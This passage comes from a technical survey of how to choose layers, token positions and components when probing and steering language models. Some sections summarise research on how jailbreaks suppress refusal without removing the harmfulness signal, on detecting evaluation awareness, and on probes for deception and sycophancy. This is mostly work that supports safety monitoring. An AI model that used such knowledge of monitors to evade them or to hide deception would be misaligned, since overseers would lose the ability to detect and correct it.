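The false-findings argument justifies these checks more than it justifies skipping layers:

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets, and keep all examples that share a word, a question or a person in the same set.
2. Train a probe at every layer, choose the layer on the validation set, and score that layer once on the test set. If there is too little data for three sets, use nested cross-validation.
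3. Correct any significance test for the number of layers.
4. Run the same sweep on an untrained copy of the network, and compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text.
5. Report the score at every layer.

Nested cross-validation repeats the choice of layer inside each round of testing. The researcher divides the data into five parts, sets one aside, and picks the layer by three-way cross-validation on the other four. The researcher then retrains the probe at that layer on all four parts and scores it on the fifth. The whole process is repeated until each part has been set aside once. For 32 layers, this takes 485 probe fits but no extra runs of the language model.

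Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias from the score, but the choice can still be unstable. In one of Jeon and colleagues' comparisons, several layers had nearly the same validation score. The chosen layer differed between two runs, and the measured benefit of training the model was 0.011 in one and 0.104 in the other. If different layers score best on different parts of the data, the researcher should report a range of layers.

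To test whether a probe works on new kinds of data, researchers have to exclude that data when choosing the layer as well as when training the probe. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for unanswerable questions transfer between datasets. By a rule set in advance, probes failed to transfer well in four of six models when the researchers chose one layer using all the datasets, and in all six when they chose the layer using only the dataset that the probe was trained on.

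The simplest correction for testing multiple layers is the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Kamiński and colleagues compared up to 49 layers, so their threshold dropped from 0.05 to about 0.001. Their weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 conversations, had a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, far below that threshold. The Bonferroni method is too strict when layers are highly correlated. An alternative is to shuffle the labels and rerun the search over all layers several hundred times, reshuffling and recording the best score each time. The best score with the real labels should be higher than nearly all of these.

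A tiny p-value rules out chance but not other explanations for a probe's success. The probes in that study predicted whether a user had given enough information for the model to answer. From the second to the fourth turn of a conversation, they scored 0.79 to 0.81 on average, while a classifier using only which words the user had typed scored 0.79. The information was in the activations, but these scores give no evidence that the probes detected more than the wording.

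An untrained copy has the same architecture with random weights. Its activations still depend on the input, unlike the random vectors in Immer and colleagues' comparison, so a probe can often read simple properties from them. In Jeon and colleagues' study, the largest advantage of a middle layer over the output was 0.202 in the trained network, but the untrained copy had an advantage of 0.183, so most of the advantage came from the architecture. One untrained copy is not enough for a close comparison, because two sets of random weights gave scores that differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115.

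If a probe scores as well on an untrained copy of the model as on the trained one, that does not prove the trained model lacks the concept. A probe that passes every check may still fail when used for steering. Fitting a subspace by patching can also produce false findings that these checks do not catch.

The full curve of scores across layers shows how much the choice of layer matters. Kamiński and colleagues' probes for whole conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the first token vectors, so luck in choosing a layer could not explain the result. But a curve this flat gives little reason to place the concept at any particular depth. Acharya and colleagues found two rises for some spelling tasks, one about 10% of the way through the network and one in the second half. Only the later rise grew with model size, which a single best-layer score would have hidden.

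## What is known about the depth at which concepts appear

The third reason for a narrow search is that researchers expect to find the concept at a particular depth. They usually believe that early layers hold surface features such as spelling and grammar, middle layers hold abstract concepts, and late layers prepare the output. Templeton and colleagues relied on this belief when they chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

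Before today's language models, researchers found that early layers of image classifiers respond to edges and textures, and later layers to parts of objects and whole objects. In 2019 Tenney and colleagues reported a similar progression in BERT. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, summarises their finding as shallow layers encoding surface and syntactic features and deeper layers encoding semantic ones. Neither finding implies that abstract concepts should be easiest to read in the middle layers, and the evidence for that is more recent.

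### Middle layers compared with the last one

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the common practice of taking a text's representation from the last layer. They used each layer's activations as embeddings, vectors that represent a whole text, and scored them on 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next word, as well as BERT and Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

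In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer outperformed the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison somewhat favours intermediate layers because it compares the best of many with a single layer. Luck could explain part of a 2% gain but could hardly explain a 16% gain. The tasks also measure the overall usefulness of the vector representing a text, so they don't show that any particular concept is strongest in the middle layers.

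Skean and colleagues connect the peak to compression. For each layer they calculate how widely the token vectors of a prompt spread out:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along their $i$-th main direction. If the vectors spread evenly over 100 directions, $S$ is about 4.6, and if they all lie along one direction, $S$ is 0. This entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, stays high throughout BERT, and is fairly even across Mamba. In a conference talk on the work, Skean and colleagues recommended testing layers between 20% and 70% of the way through a model. They also reported that picking the layer with the lowest entropy improved performance by 5% to 10% without labelled data.

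Four of the five image models that Skean and colleagues tested kept improving up to the last layers instead of peaking in the middle. The fifth, AIM, learns to predict the next patch of an image and did best in the middle. They concluded that training a model to predict what comes next causes the middle peak. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT learns to fill in hidden words and also did best before its last layer, while image models trained to fill in hidden patches did not. Still, the results are a good reason not to apply the middle-layer rule to every kind of network.

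### How the last layers prepare the output

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured the layer at which predictions become final in small 12-layer models trained from scratch. On average, the word the model ended up predicting became the top candidate at layer 9.2 and remained so through the last layer. At 39% of positions, it became the top candidate only at the last layer.

Until the last four layers, most of what the layers add to the residual stream is nearly at right angles to the directions that the final step reads. Attention head outputs stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from the final prediction at every layer. MLP outputs stayed at about 85 degrees for most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

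Oskin argues that this arrangement protects the prediction. Attention heads average information from several positions, and if that information already lay along the output directions, the averaging would mix the predictions for those positions. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that the heads average by 10 degrees towards the output directions. This did 64 times as much damage to the model's predictions as a random rotation of the same size, but only 1.05 times as much when the averaging across positions was removed.

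These were small models, and larger ones may differ. But the result helps explain why the logit lens often detects little in the middle layers. The lens measures activations only along the output directions, so a researcher who picks the first layer where it gives a clear result will tend to pick a late one, even if the concept was present much earlier.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the middle layers that Anthropic published in July 2026. The lens is designed to find words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

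A small change to the residual stream at one layer passes through all the later layers and changes the final one. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect for very small changes. For layer $\ell$, the lens averages it over many prompts and positions:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \le t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,s}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and $z_t$ is the residual stream at the last layer and position $t$, which is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's usual final step:

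$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every vocabulary entry, "norm" is the usual rescaling, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so the activation goes into the final step unchanged. This works well near the end of the network, where few layers remain, and less well in earlier layers.

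The averaging matters because a single prompt shows only what the model does with a concept in that context. The tuned lens also adapts to each layer, using a learned correction, but it is trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to give the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

The matrices take a fair amount of computation to produce. Each prompt needs one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 8B, the example model, the 1,000 prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used would take about 4.1 million passes. Ten prompts work nearly as well and would take about 41,000. Once the matrices have been produced, reading all the layers for a new text takes one forward pass and some multiplications that take little computation.

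### Three bands of layers

The lens's readings changed with depth in an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". At intermediate layers the top words included "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the final layers the top reading became "edly", the text the model was about to write.

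Across many texts, the readings fell into three bands:

| Share of depth | What the lens shows |
|---|---|
| First 38% | Mostly noise |
| 38% to 92% | Abstract content that persists across neighbouring positions |
| Last 8% | The next word |

Several measurements put the boundaries in about the same places. The concentration of scores on a few words was near zero in the first third of the network and then rose. The rate at which the same word stayed on top at nearby positions was close to chance in the early layers, high in the middle and low again at the end. The match between the lens's top words and the model's actual next word rose slowly through the middle and jumped in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers, so the boundaries are accurate to about 4% of the depth at best. In the example model, the middle band would cover roughly layers 12 to 29.

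The content of the middle band affects what the model does. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives an example in which the model is prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the network, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6.

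The early band is harder to interpret because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the model may hold content there that the lens can't resolve. They therefore measured activations without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country's name, they replaced the name's starting vector with a blend of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This is good evidence that something changes at that depth, at least for country names.

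The early layers may contain concepts that the lens misses. The lens covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, and the part of the activations it describes never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 93% of the variance of a typical concept's vector lay outside that part. A probe can use the whole activation, so it may find a concept at a layer where the lens shows only noise.

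### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic asked Nanda for a public review, published as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). It includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. The core claims held up, but the bands of layers were less distinct. Nanda saw four or five bands in total, with two or three overlapping ones where Gurnee and colleagues had described a single middle band.

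The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate in Qwen, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. The arithmetic failure matters for choosing layers because the original result in Claude was some of the clearest evidence of processing in stages. The intermediate results of a calculation had appeared at successive depths, in the order the calculation needs them.

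*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (Hoel, 2026) raises a stronger objection to the three bands. It reports that someone outside Anthropic ran a similar analysis on a range of open models and found no sharp three-part division. Hoel treats this as an early result because it was not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues themselves note that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some of the layers makes it look sharper. They also call their choice of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc". For someone deciding where to search, a gradual transition makes 38% and 92% poor cut-off points but is not otherwise a serious problem.

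In an informal test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the logit lens recovered the model's next word better than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The logit lens was also better at predicting words up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have had the advantage. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. GPT-2 may be unusual, because the logit lens works particularly well on it, but the result is still a reason to compare the two lenses on the model being studied before using either to choose a layer.

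### Concepts that form over several layers

Even if a concept is abstract, it may not have one location. Henry tracked seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, through 35 models. For each concept, Henry compared texts that express it with texts that don't and calculated how far apart the two groups were at each layer $l$:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(l)} - \bar h_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^{(l)}\big)}}$$

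The numerator is the distance between the groups' average activations, and the denominator is the typical spread within a group, where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance. A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around a peak in this curve, bounded by the low points on either side.

On average, a concept had 2.20 zones per model. In Pythia 1.4B, for example, the order of events in time had one peak at layer 4 (17% of the way through the model) and another at layer 12 (50%). The directions at different peaks are usually dissimilar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.41 across the concepts with more than one peak, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A probe trained at one peak would therefore probably do poorly at another, and a researcher who reports only the best layer would miss the other peak.

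The number of zones depends on how small a peak the method accepts. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% of the curve's maximum raised the total number of zones across the seven concepts from 7 to 10. The method also assigns every layer to some zone, so it cannot show that a concept is missing from part of the network.

Henry also tested whether it is better to train a probe just after a zone ends than at its peak. The later layer was more precise in 341 of 493 cases. But it had no significant advantage over other layers at similar depth, so most of the benefit seems to come from going deeper.

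### Concepts that appear in the first layers

Some concepts don't need the middle layers. The vector that enters the first layer already identifies the token, so any property that depends only on that token is available from the start, though not necessarily in a form that a linear probe can read. Spelling is the clearest example. Acharya and colleagues' probes for some spelling tasks first improved only about 10% of the way through the network. Henry also cites work that found curved structures in early layers for counting characters.

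Abstract concepts can appear to form in early layers if particular words signal them. Henry found zones in the first two layers for dozens of concept-model pairs, mostly for concepts with strong verbal cues. Credibility formed in the first quarter of the network in 9 of 28 models, but in GPT-2 XL its highest peak was at 94% of the network's depth. Word cues plausibly explain the early zones, but Henry's direct test did not confirm this. The directions at the early peaks were no closer to the vectors of related words than the directions at the late peaks.

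The test sentences can cause the same problem in studies of social bias. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied probes for four kinds of bias in six open models. A typical test compares "He is a doctor" with "She is a doctor", so one word reveals the label. Hai and Li average the activations over all tokens, so this word contributes to the average at every layer, including the first.

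On such pairs the probes had an AUROC of about 1.0. Under Hai and Li's model of the data, the highest possible score is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the distance between the two groups relative to their spread, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $s = 4$ the maximum is already 0.998, and Hai and Li measured values of about 8 to 40. Two layers could differ fivefold in how well they separate the groups and still both score 1.0, so the score gives no basis for preferring one of them. In Hai and Li's example of a realistic collection, where about 70% of the sentences mention no demographic attribute, the score drops to 0.70. A researcher looking for an abstract concept should therefore include texts that express it without the obvious words. Otherwise a sweep may favour the first layers, or no layer in particular.

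### Whether relative depth carries over between models

When a layer works in one model, researchers often use the layer at the same fraction of the depth in another. For this to work, concepts should at least appear in a similar order in different models. Henry tested this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

The first version of Henry's paper reported a median correlation of 0.473 between each model's order of concepts and the average order, with a positive value in every model. The second version withdrew this result. In a new analysis of 29 models, the median was only 0.05, and 12 models had negative values. The difference depends partly on how one picks a concept's main zone. Picking the zone with the highest peak, instead of the one with the best combined score, raised the median to 0.43 on the same data. A companion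 study of 17 concepts in 28 models found 0.404. Models probably share a moderate tendency in the order of concepts, but it is too weak to predict a given concept's layer in a given model.

Other comparisons between models also give mixed results. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their key findings on a smaller and a larger Claude model, but models from one company may share much of their design and training. The best depth for a probe differed widely between the multimodal models in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. Skean and colleagues found that entropy dropped more sharply in the middle layers of larger Pythia models.

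A concept's direction carries over from one model to another even less well than its depth. Oskin compared two models that differed only in their random seed and found that their concepts lay in nearly unrelated directions, even after aligning the models by their output directions. A researcher who reuses a depth from another model still has to refit the direction.

Reusing a depth range from earlier work prevents the choice of layers from inflating a study's scores, because the range is fixed without looking at the study's own labels. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a search for signs that a model knows it is being tested. The study applied the 38% to 92% range from Anthropic's work to a model with 63 fitted lens layers, which gives roughly layers 24 to 58. However, the signal in the new model may lie outside that range.

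Small errors in the conversion are easy to make. Some software counts the token vectors before the first layer as layer 0, while Henry uses 0 for the output of the first layer. In a 12-layer model, an error of one layer moves the search by about 8% of the depth.

### Using depth to order a search

The evidence supports starting in the middle layers when searching for an abstract concept in a language model that predicts the next word. If the search finds nothing there, the natural next step is the early layers for a concept tied to particular words, or the late layers for one tied to what the model is about to write. The evidence does not support concluding that the concept is absent without searching the remaining layers.

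Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that the example model represents a concept in its middle 16 layers, and a 10% chance that it does so only in the other 16. Suppose also that searching the half that contains the concept finds it 90% of the time. If a search of the middle half finds nothing, there is still a 22% chance that the model represents the concept, mostly because it may be in the layers not yet searched. If a search of the other half also finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%.

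The second half of this search takes very little compute with linear probes, so there is rarely a reason to skip it. With steering or SAEs, it may take too much. Researchers who skip it for that reason should report that they did not find the concept in layers 9 to 24, not that the model lacks it.

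## Choosing the token position and the component

After choosing a layer, a researcher must also choose which token positions and which component to read activations from. The wrong choice of either can cause them to miss a concept that the layer contains. In models that predict the next word, attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at a given token cannot contain information from later words.

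### Common token positions

Researchers usually search at the last token of the prompt. Attention can bring information there from the whole prompt, and the model uses this position to predict the first word of its answer, so it is a natural place to look for what the model is about to do. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) estimates the chance of a refusal from the next-word probabilities at this position, since refusals tend to start with the same few words. Searching there assumes that attention has already gathered the concept at that position, which is less likely if the concept does not help predict the next words.

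In chat models, "the last token" is ambiguous because the software adds formatting tokens after the user's text to end the user's turn and open the assistant's. *COSMIC* (2025) computes a candidate refusal direction at each of the last five positions in every layer, then selects among them. In the example model, Llama 3.1 8B, that would give 160 candidates. A later section covers methods that select positions automatically.

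If the text already contains an answer, researchers can read the activation at the answer token, assuming that the model evaluates the answer while processing it. In multiple-choice questions, this token is often the letter A or B. Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order of the options, since otherwise a probe can learn the letter instead of the concept.

Another option is to average over all tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the standard version as the mean of a linear probe's scores:

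$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ contains the probe's weights. Averaging works well if many tokens carry the concept, but it dilutes a concept that only a few carry. Suppose the concept raises the probe's score by the same amount at $k$ of the $n$ tokens, and the noise at each token is independent. Averaging divides the signal by $n/k$ and the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so it beats reading a single token that carries the concept only if $k$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$. In a prompt of 200 tokens, at least 15 must carry the concept. Noise at neighbouring tokens is usually correlated, which raises this minimum.

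An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead of weighting them equally. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe on DeepSeek-R1 reached 88% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, compared with 32% for a linear probe. The attention probe scored 28% when trained on random labels, so it had not simply learned the task by itself. However, the attention and linear probes used the same training settings, which may have suited the linear probe less well.

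### Where the last token of a name falls short

For facts about a person or place, researchers usually read the last token of the name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier work that found facts about the Space Needle concentrated at "le", the last piece of "Needle". At "Space", the next word could still be "Jam" or "Station", so the model can't add information about Seattle yet.

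Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name can be recovered from the activation at its last token. They inserted that activation into a new run without the original text, along with a learned vector that prompted the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. With the original text available, one of them, Phi-2, improved from 64% to 93%. Models therefore often attend to the earlier tokens of a name instead of storing all of it at the last one.

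A name's frequency in typical training text mattered more than its number of tokens. A rare name such as "Mandelbrot", which ends in the token "t", is especially difficult. However, the test measures whether the model can reproduce the name, and a probe for a person's profession may still work when the model can't. Morand and colleagues also counted "New York City" as an error if the original text had "NYC". They found that averaging over a name's tokens helped, so averaging is a sensible alternative for rare names. A researcher should at least report accuracy separately for common and rare names.

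The convention also fails when the decisive information comes after the name. In "Paris, Texas", the activations at "Paris" can't indicate which city is meant, because "Texas" comes later. But surrounding words are usually a poor substitute for the name. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that blocking attention from the output position to the name, while leaving the surrounding context available, made the model mostly produce wrong names or no name. The exception was context containing descriptions closely associated with the person or place.

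In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters that implied traits such as patience or bravery. They read the residual stream at the full stops, which had worked better than random tokens in preliminary tests. Their probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly. It often identified the previous character's trait too, but from a different direction, and the weights for the two had a correlation of only 0.11. A probe trained on the current character would therefore probably miss the same trait at the next character's tokens. The model also used the two directions differently. To answer whether anyone in a story was tall, it used only the information about each character at that character's own tokens, although a probe could also read it at the next character's tokens.

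### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Two related concepts can be easiest to read at different positions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether chat models distinguish a harmful request from one they will refuse. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens after the instruction, so they compared the last token of the instruction with the last formatting token.

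Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two groups cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions. At each position, they computed one cluster for refused harmful requests and one for accepted harmless requests, then checked which cluster was closer to the requests that the model had handled wrongly:

| Position | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
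|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Last formatting token | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports results for neighbouring positions. On average over the middle layers, the last token of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of exception were grouped by harmfulness in every model. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

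To test the directions causally, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect this judgement is weaker, because steering along it may simply make the word "No" more likely. A co-author agreed in a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the refusal direction may promote refusal words more than a true decision to decline.

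The difference matters for safety monitors because some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 detected 75% of jailbreaks based on persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, detected 17.8% of them.

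The end of the instruction is also a problematic position because the token there varies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined harm directions in 75 training runs and found that the identity of the last token explained the readings in 71 of them. If harmless requests in the data end in a question mark more often than harmful ones, a probe can score well by detecting punctuation. Researchers can avoid this by giving both groups the same endings or by subtracting the average reading for each ending.

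Two positions may also be too few. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* found signs of refusal at important words within the prompt and across intermediate layers, so the last formatting token is a good starting point but not the only place to look.

### What each component can contain

The table compares the components of the example model.

| Component | Numbers per site | Sites per token | Contents |
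|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 32 | The token's starting vector and everything added so far |
| Attention head | 128 | 1,024 | What one head brings from this and earlier tokens |
| MLP output | 4,096 | 32 | What one layer's MLP adds |
| MLP neurons | 14,336 | 32 | The values from which the MLP computes its output |

Wehner and colleagues compare the residual stream to a program's memory, and heads and MLPs to its computations. A probe on the residual stream can find information that earlier layers added, but a probe on the MLP output at layer 20 will find information about a city only if that MLP adds something related to it. Failing to find a concept in one head or MLP is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the layer. Finding a concept there is better evidence of which part of the network handles it than finding it in the residual stream, although an attention head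 may only be copying something that an earlier layer computed at another token.

Storing the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer takes the same space as storing the residual stream, since each head has 128 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096. A probe on one head is also less able to fit random labels, though chance inflates the best score among 1,024 heads more than the best among 32 layers.

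### Inference-time intervention

The best-known method that searches individual heads is inference-time intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used to make LLaMA models answer more truthfully. They trained a probe on each head at the last token to predict whether an answer was true, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best one in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% on the validation data. Luck can't explain this, because if all 1,024 heads were useless, the best would be expected to reach only about 55% on a validation set of that size.

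They then ranked the heads by accuracy and steered only the top $K$. At every new token, they shifted the output $x$ of each selected head:

$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truthful direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made the answers less helpful, so Li and colleagues tuned $K$ and $\alpha$ by trial and error.

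They steered heads to avoid changing irrelevant parts of the model. Later work keeps this idea. *IDEEA* (2026) warns that steering heads whose probes do no better than chance only adds noise, and *REAL* (2025) warns that steering the wrong heads can severely degrade the model. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) changed the probe to a small neural network and the position to an average over the last several tokens. The residual stream is still the most common place to steer, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026).

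### Direct comparisons

The best recent comparison favours attention heads, most clearly for steering. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied how often models abandon a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. They concluded that linear probes separate this behaviour best in a small set of heads in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 4B, probes also did well elsewhere, with 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP activations. But steering either of these barely helped, or made the problem worse:

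| Where they steered | Gemma 3 4B: correct answers abandoned | Llama 3.2 3B: correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In Llama, a random direction in the heads worked slightly better than the probe directions in the residual stream or MLP, so the small improvements from those probe directions may have little to do with sycophancy. The heads had an advantage, though, because Genadi and colleagues tuned the number of heads as well as the strength. The high probe accuracy may also partly reflect wording, because sycophantic replies in the data often contain apologies and the probes already scored well in early layers.

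The choice of component seems to make little difference for detecting harmful requests. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on the instruction-tuned version of the example model. Probes on the combined output of a layer's heads averaged 0.90 accuracy on test data, compared with 0.89 for probes on the residual stream. On data from other sources, the averages were 0.65 and 0.60 respectively. This second test is weak evidence for preferring attention outputs, because it used only 200 prompts and the harmless half was maths problems.

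The residual stream is better than attention outputs for finding properties of the word itself. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes for word identity scored about 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream in the middle layers, but only 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs. This makes sense because attention mainly brings in information from other tokens.

### An argument against the residual stream

In a post submitted to LessWrong, Cappelli argued that safety researchers should probe MLP outputs at 40% to 70% of the depth instead of the residual stream, because the stream mixes the current layer's result with everything that came before. Cappelli measured separation as one minus the cosine similarity between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In layer 16 of Phi-3 Mini, separation was 0.063 for the residual stream and 0.392 for the MLP output, about six times as high. In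 Llama 3 8B, separation was twice as high for the MLP output as for the residual stream.

This measure can change even when a probe's accuracy does not. Suppose the average activations for two groups are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0, so the separation is 1. Now add $(3, 3)$ to every activation, giving averages of $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$. The cosine similarity rises to 0.96 and the separation falls to 0.04, but the groups are as far apart as before. A linear probe can adjust its threshold and classify every example as accurately as before. The residual stream may well contain a large shared component like this. It may also contain extra noise that makes probing harder, but Cappelli's measure can't distinguish the two.

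Punctuation could also account for part of the separation. The published code reads the last token by default, and six of its eight harmless prompts end in a question mark, compared with three of its eight harmful ones. The code also reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the comparison with MLP outputs.

Genadi and colleagues measured probe accuracy directly and found it slightly higher on the residual stream than on the MLP, though for a different concept. Cappelli's results are a reason to add MLP outputs to a sweep, but not to drop the residual stream. Adding them takes only 32 more probes per token position in the example model.

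### One prompt, two concepts

Suppose a user gives the example model the prompt "Explain how to get into the Space Needle without paying." A researcher wants to know whether the model represents the landmark's city and whether it is about to refuse.

The first place to look for the city is the residual stream at the last token of "Needle", starting in the early and middle layers. The residual stream is a better first choice than a single head or MLP because the researcher doesn't yet know which part of the network adds the information about the city. If the probe works for famous landmarks but not obscure ones, the next step is to average the residual stream over all the tokens of the name.

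A search for refusal should start in the middle layers of the residual stream at the last formatting token, then move to the other formatting tokens. "Needle" is the wrong position because the model has not yet processed "without paying" at that point. A researcher who also wants to change the refusal should test steering at the same residual stream sites and in the attention heads with the most accurate probes. To detect that the request is harmful, a researcher should start at the full stop after "paying" and use training prompts that all end in a full stop.

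## Choosing a layer for a probe

A researcher who has settled on a token position and a component can choose the layer by measurement. For someone who only wants to read a concept, the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on every training example and save the activations at all layers.
2. Fit a cheap probe at each layer.
3. Score each probe by cross-validation on the training data and pick the layer with the highest score.
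4. If several layers score the same, take the earliest.
5. Test the probe at that layer on data of a different kind.

Choosing the layer without the test data avoids selection bias. Comparing models also requires testing the same number of candidate layers in each. Acharya and colleagues first tested every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score, then switched to 12 evenly spaced layers per model.

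### Three behaviours in one model

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) followed this procedure on the instruction-tuned version of the example model, Llama 3.1 8B. They built probes for deception, high-stakes situations, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

Each pair in Bajwa and Poesio's deception data presents the same true fact twice, once after a system prompt that describes the assistant as honest and once after a prompt that describes it as deceptive. They read only the tokens of the fact, because the system prompt reveals the label. For high-stakes situations, they read the user's message without its formatting tokens, which made up 53% of a training example and diluted the signal. For sycophancy, they read only the reply.

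At each of the 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio averaged the activations over these tokens and built a class-mean probe. Its direction $\theta$ is the difference between the two class averages, which is also often used as a steering vector, and its score for an activation $x$ is $\theta \cdot x$. They chose this probe because it needs no training beyond computing the two averages. They also plotted a logistic regression probe at every layer as a check, but they chose the layer using the class-mean probe. A simple probe could in principle lead to the wrong layer, but it often performs nearly as well as a more complex one. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probed for whether medical statements were correct. A class-mean probe matched logistic regression at the same layer, and a small neural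 network did not do meaningfully better.

For cross-validation, Bajwa and Poesio divided the training data into five parts and kept both members of each pair in the same part. They scored layers by AUROC because it needs no threshold and was also the metric for their final evaluation.

The table shows the results for the class-mean probe:

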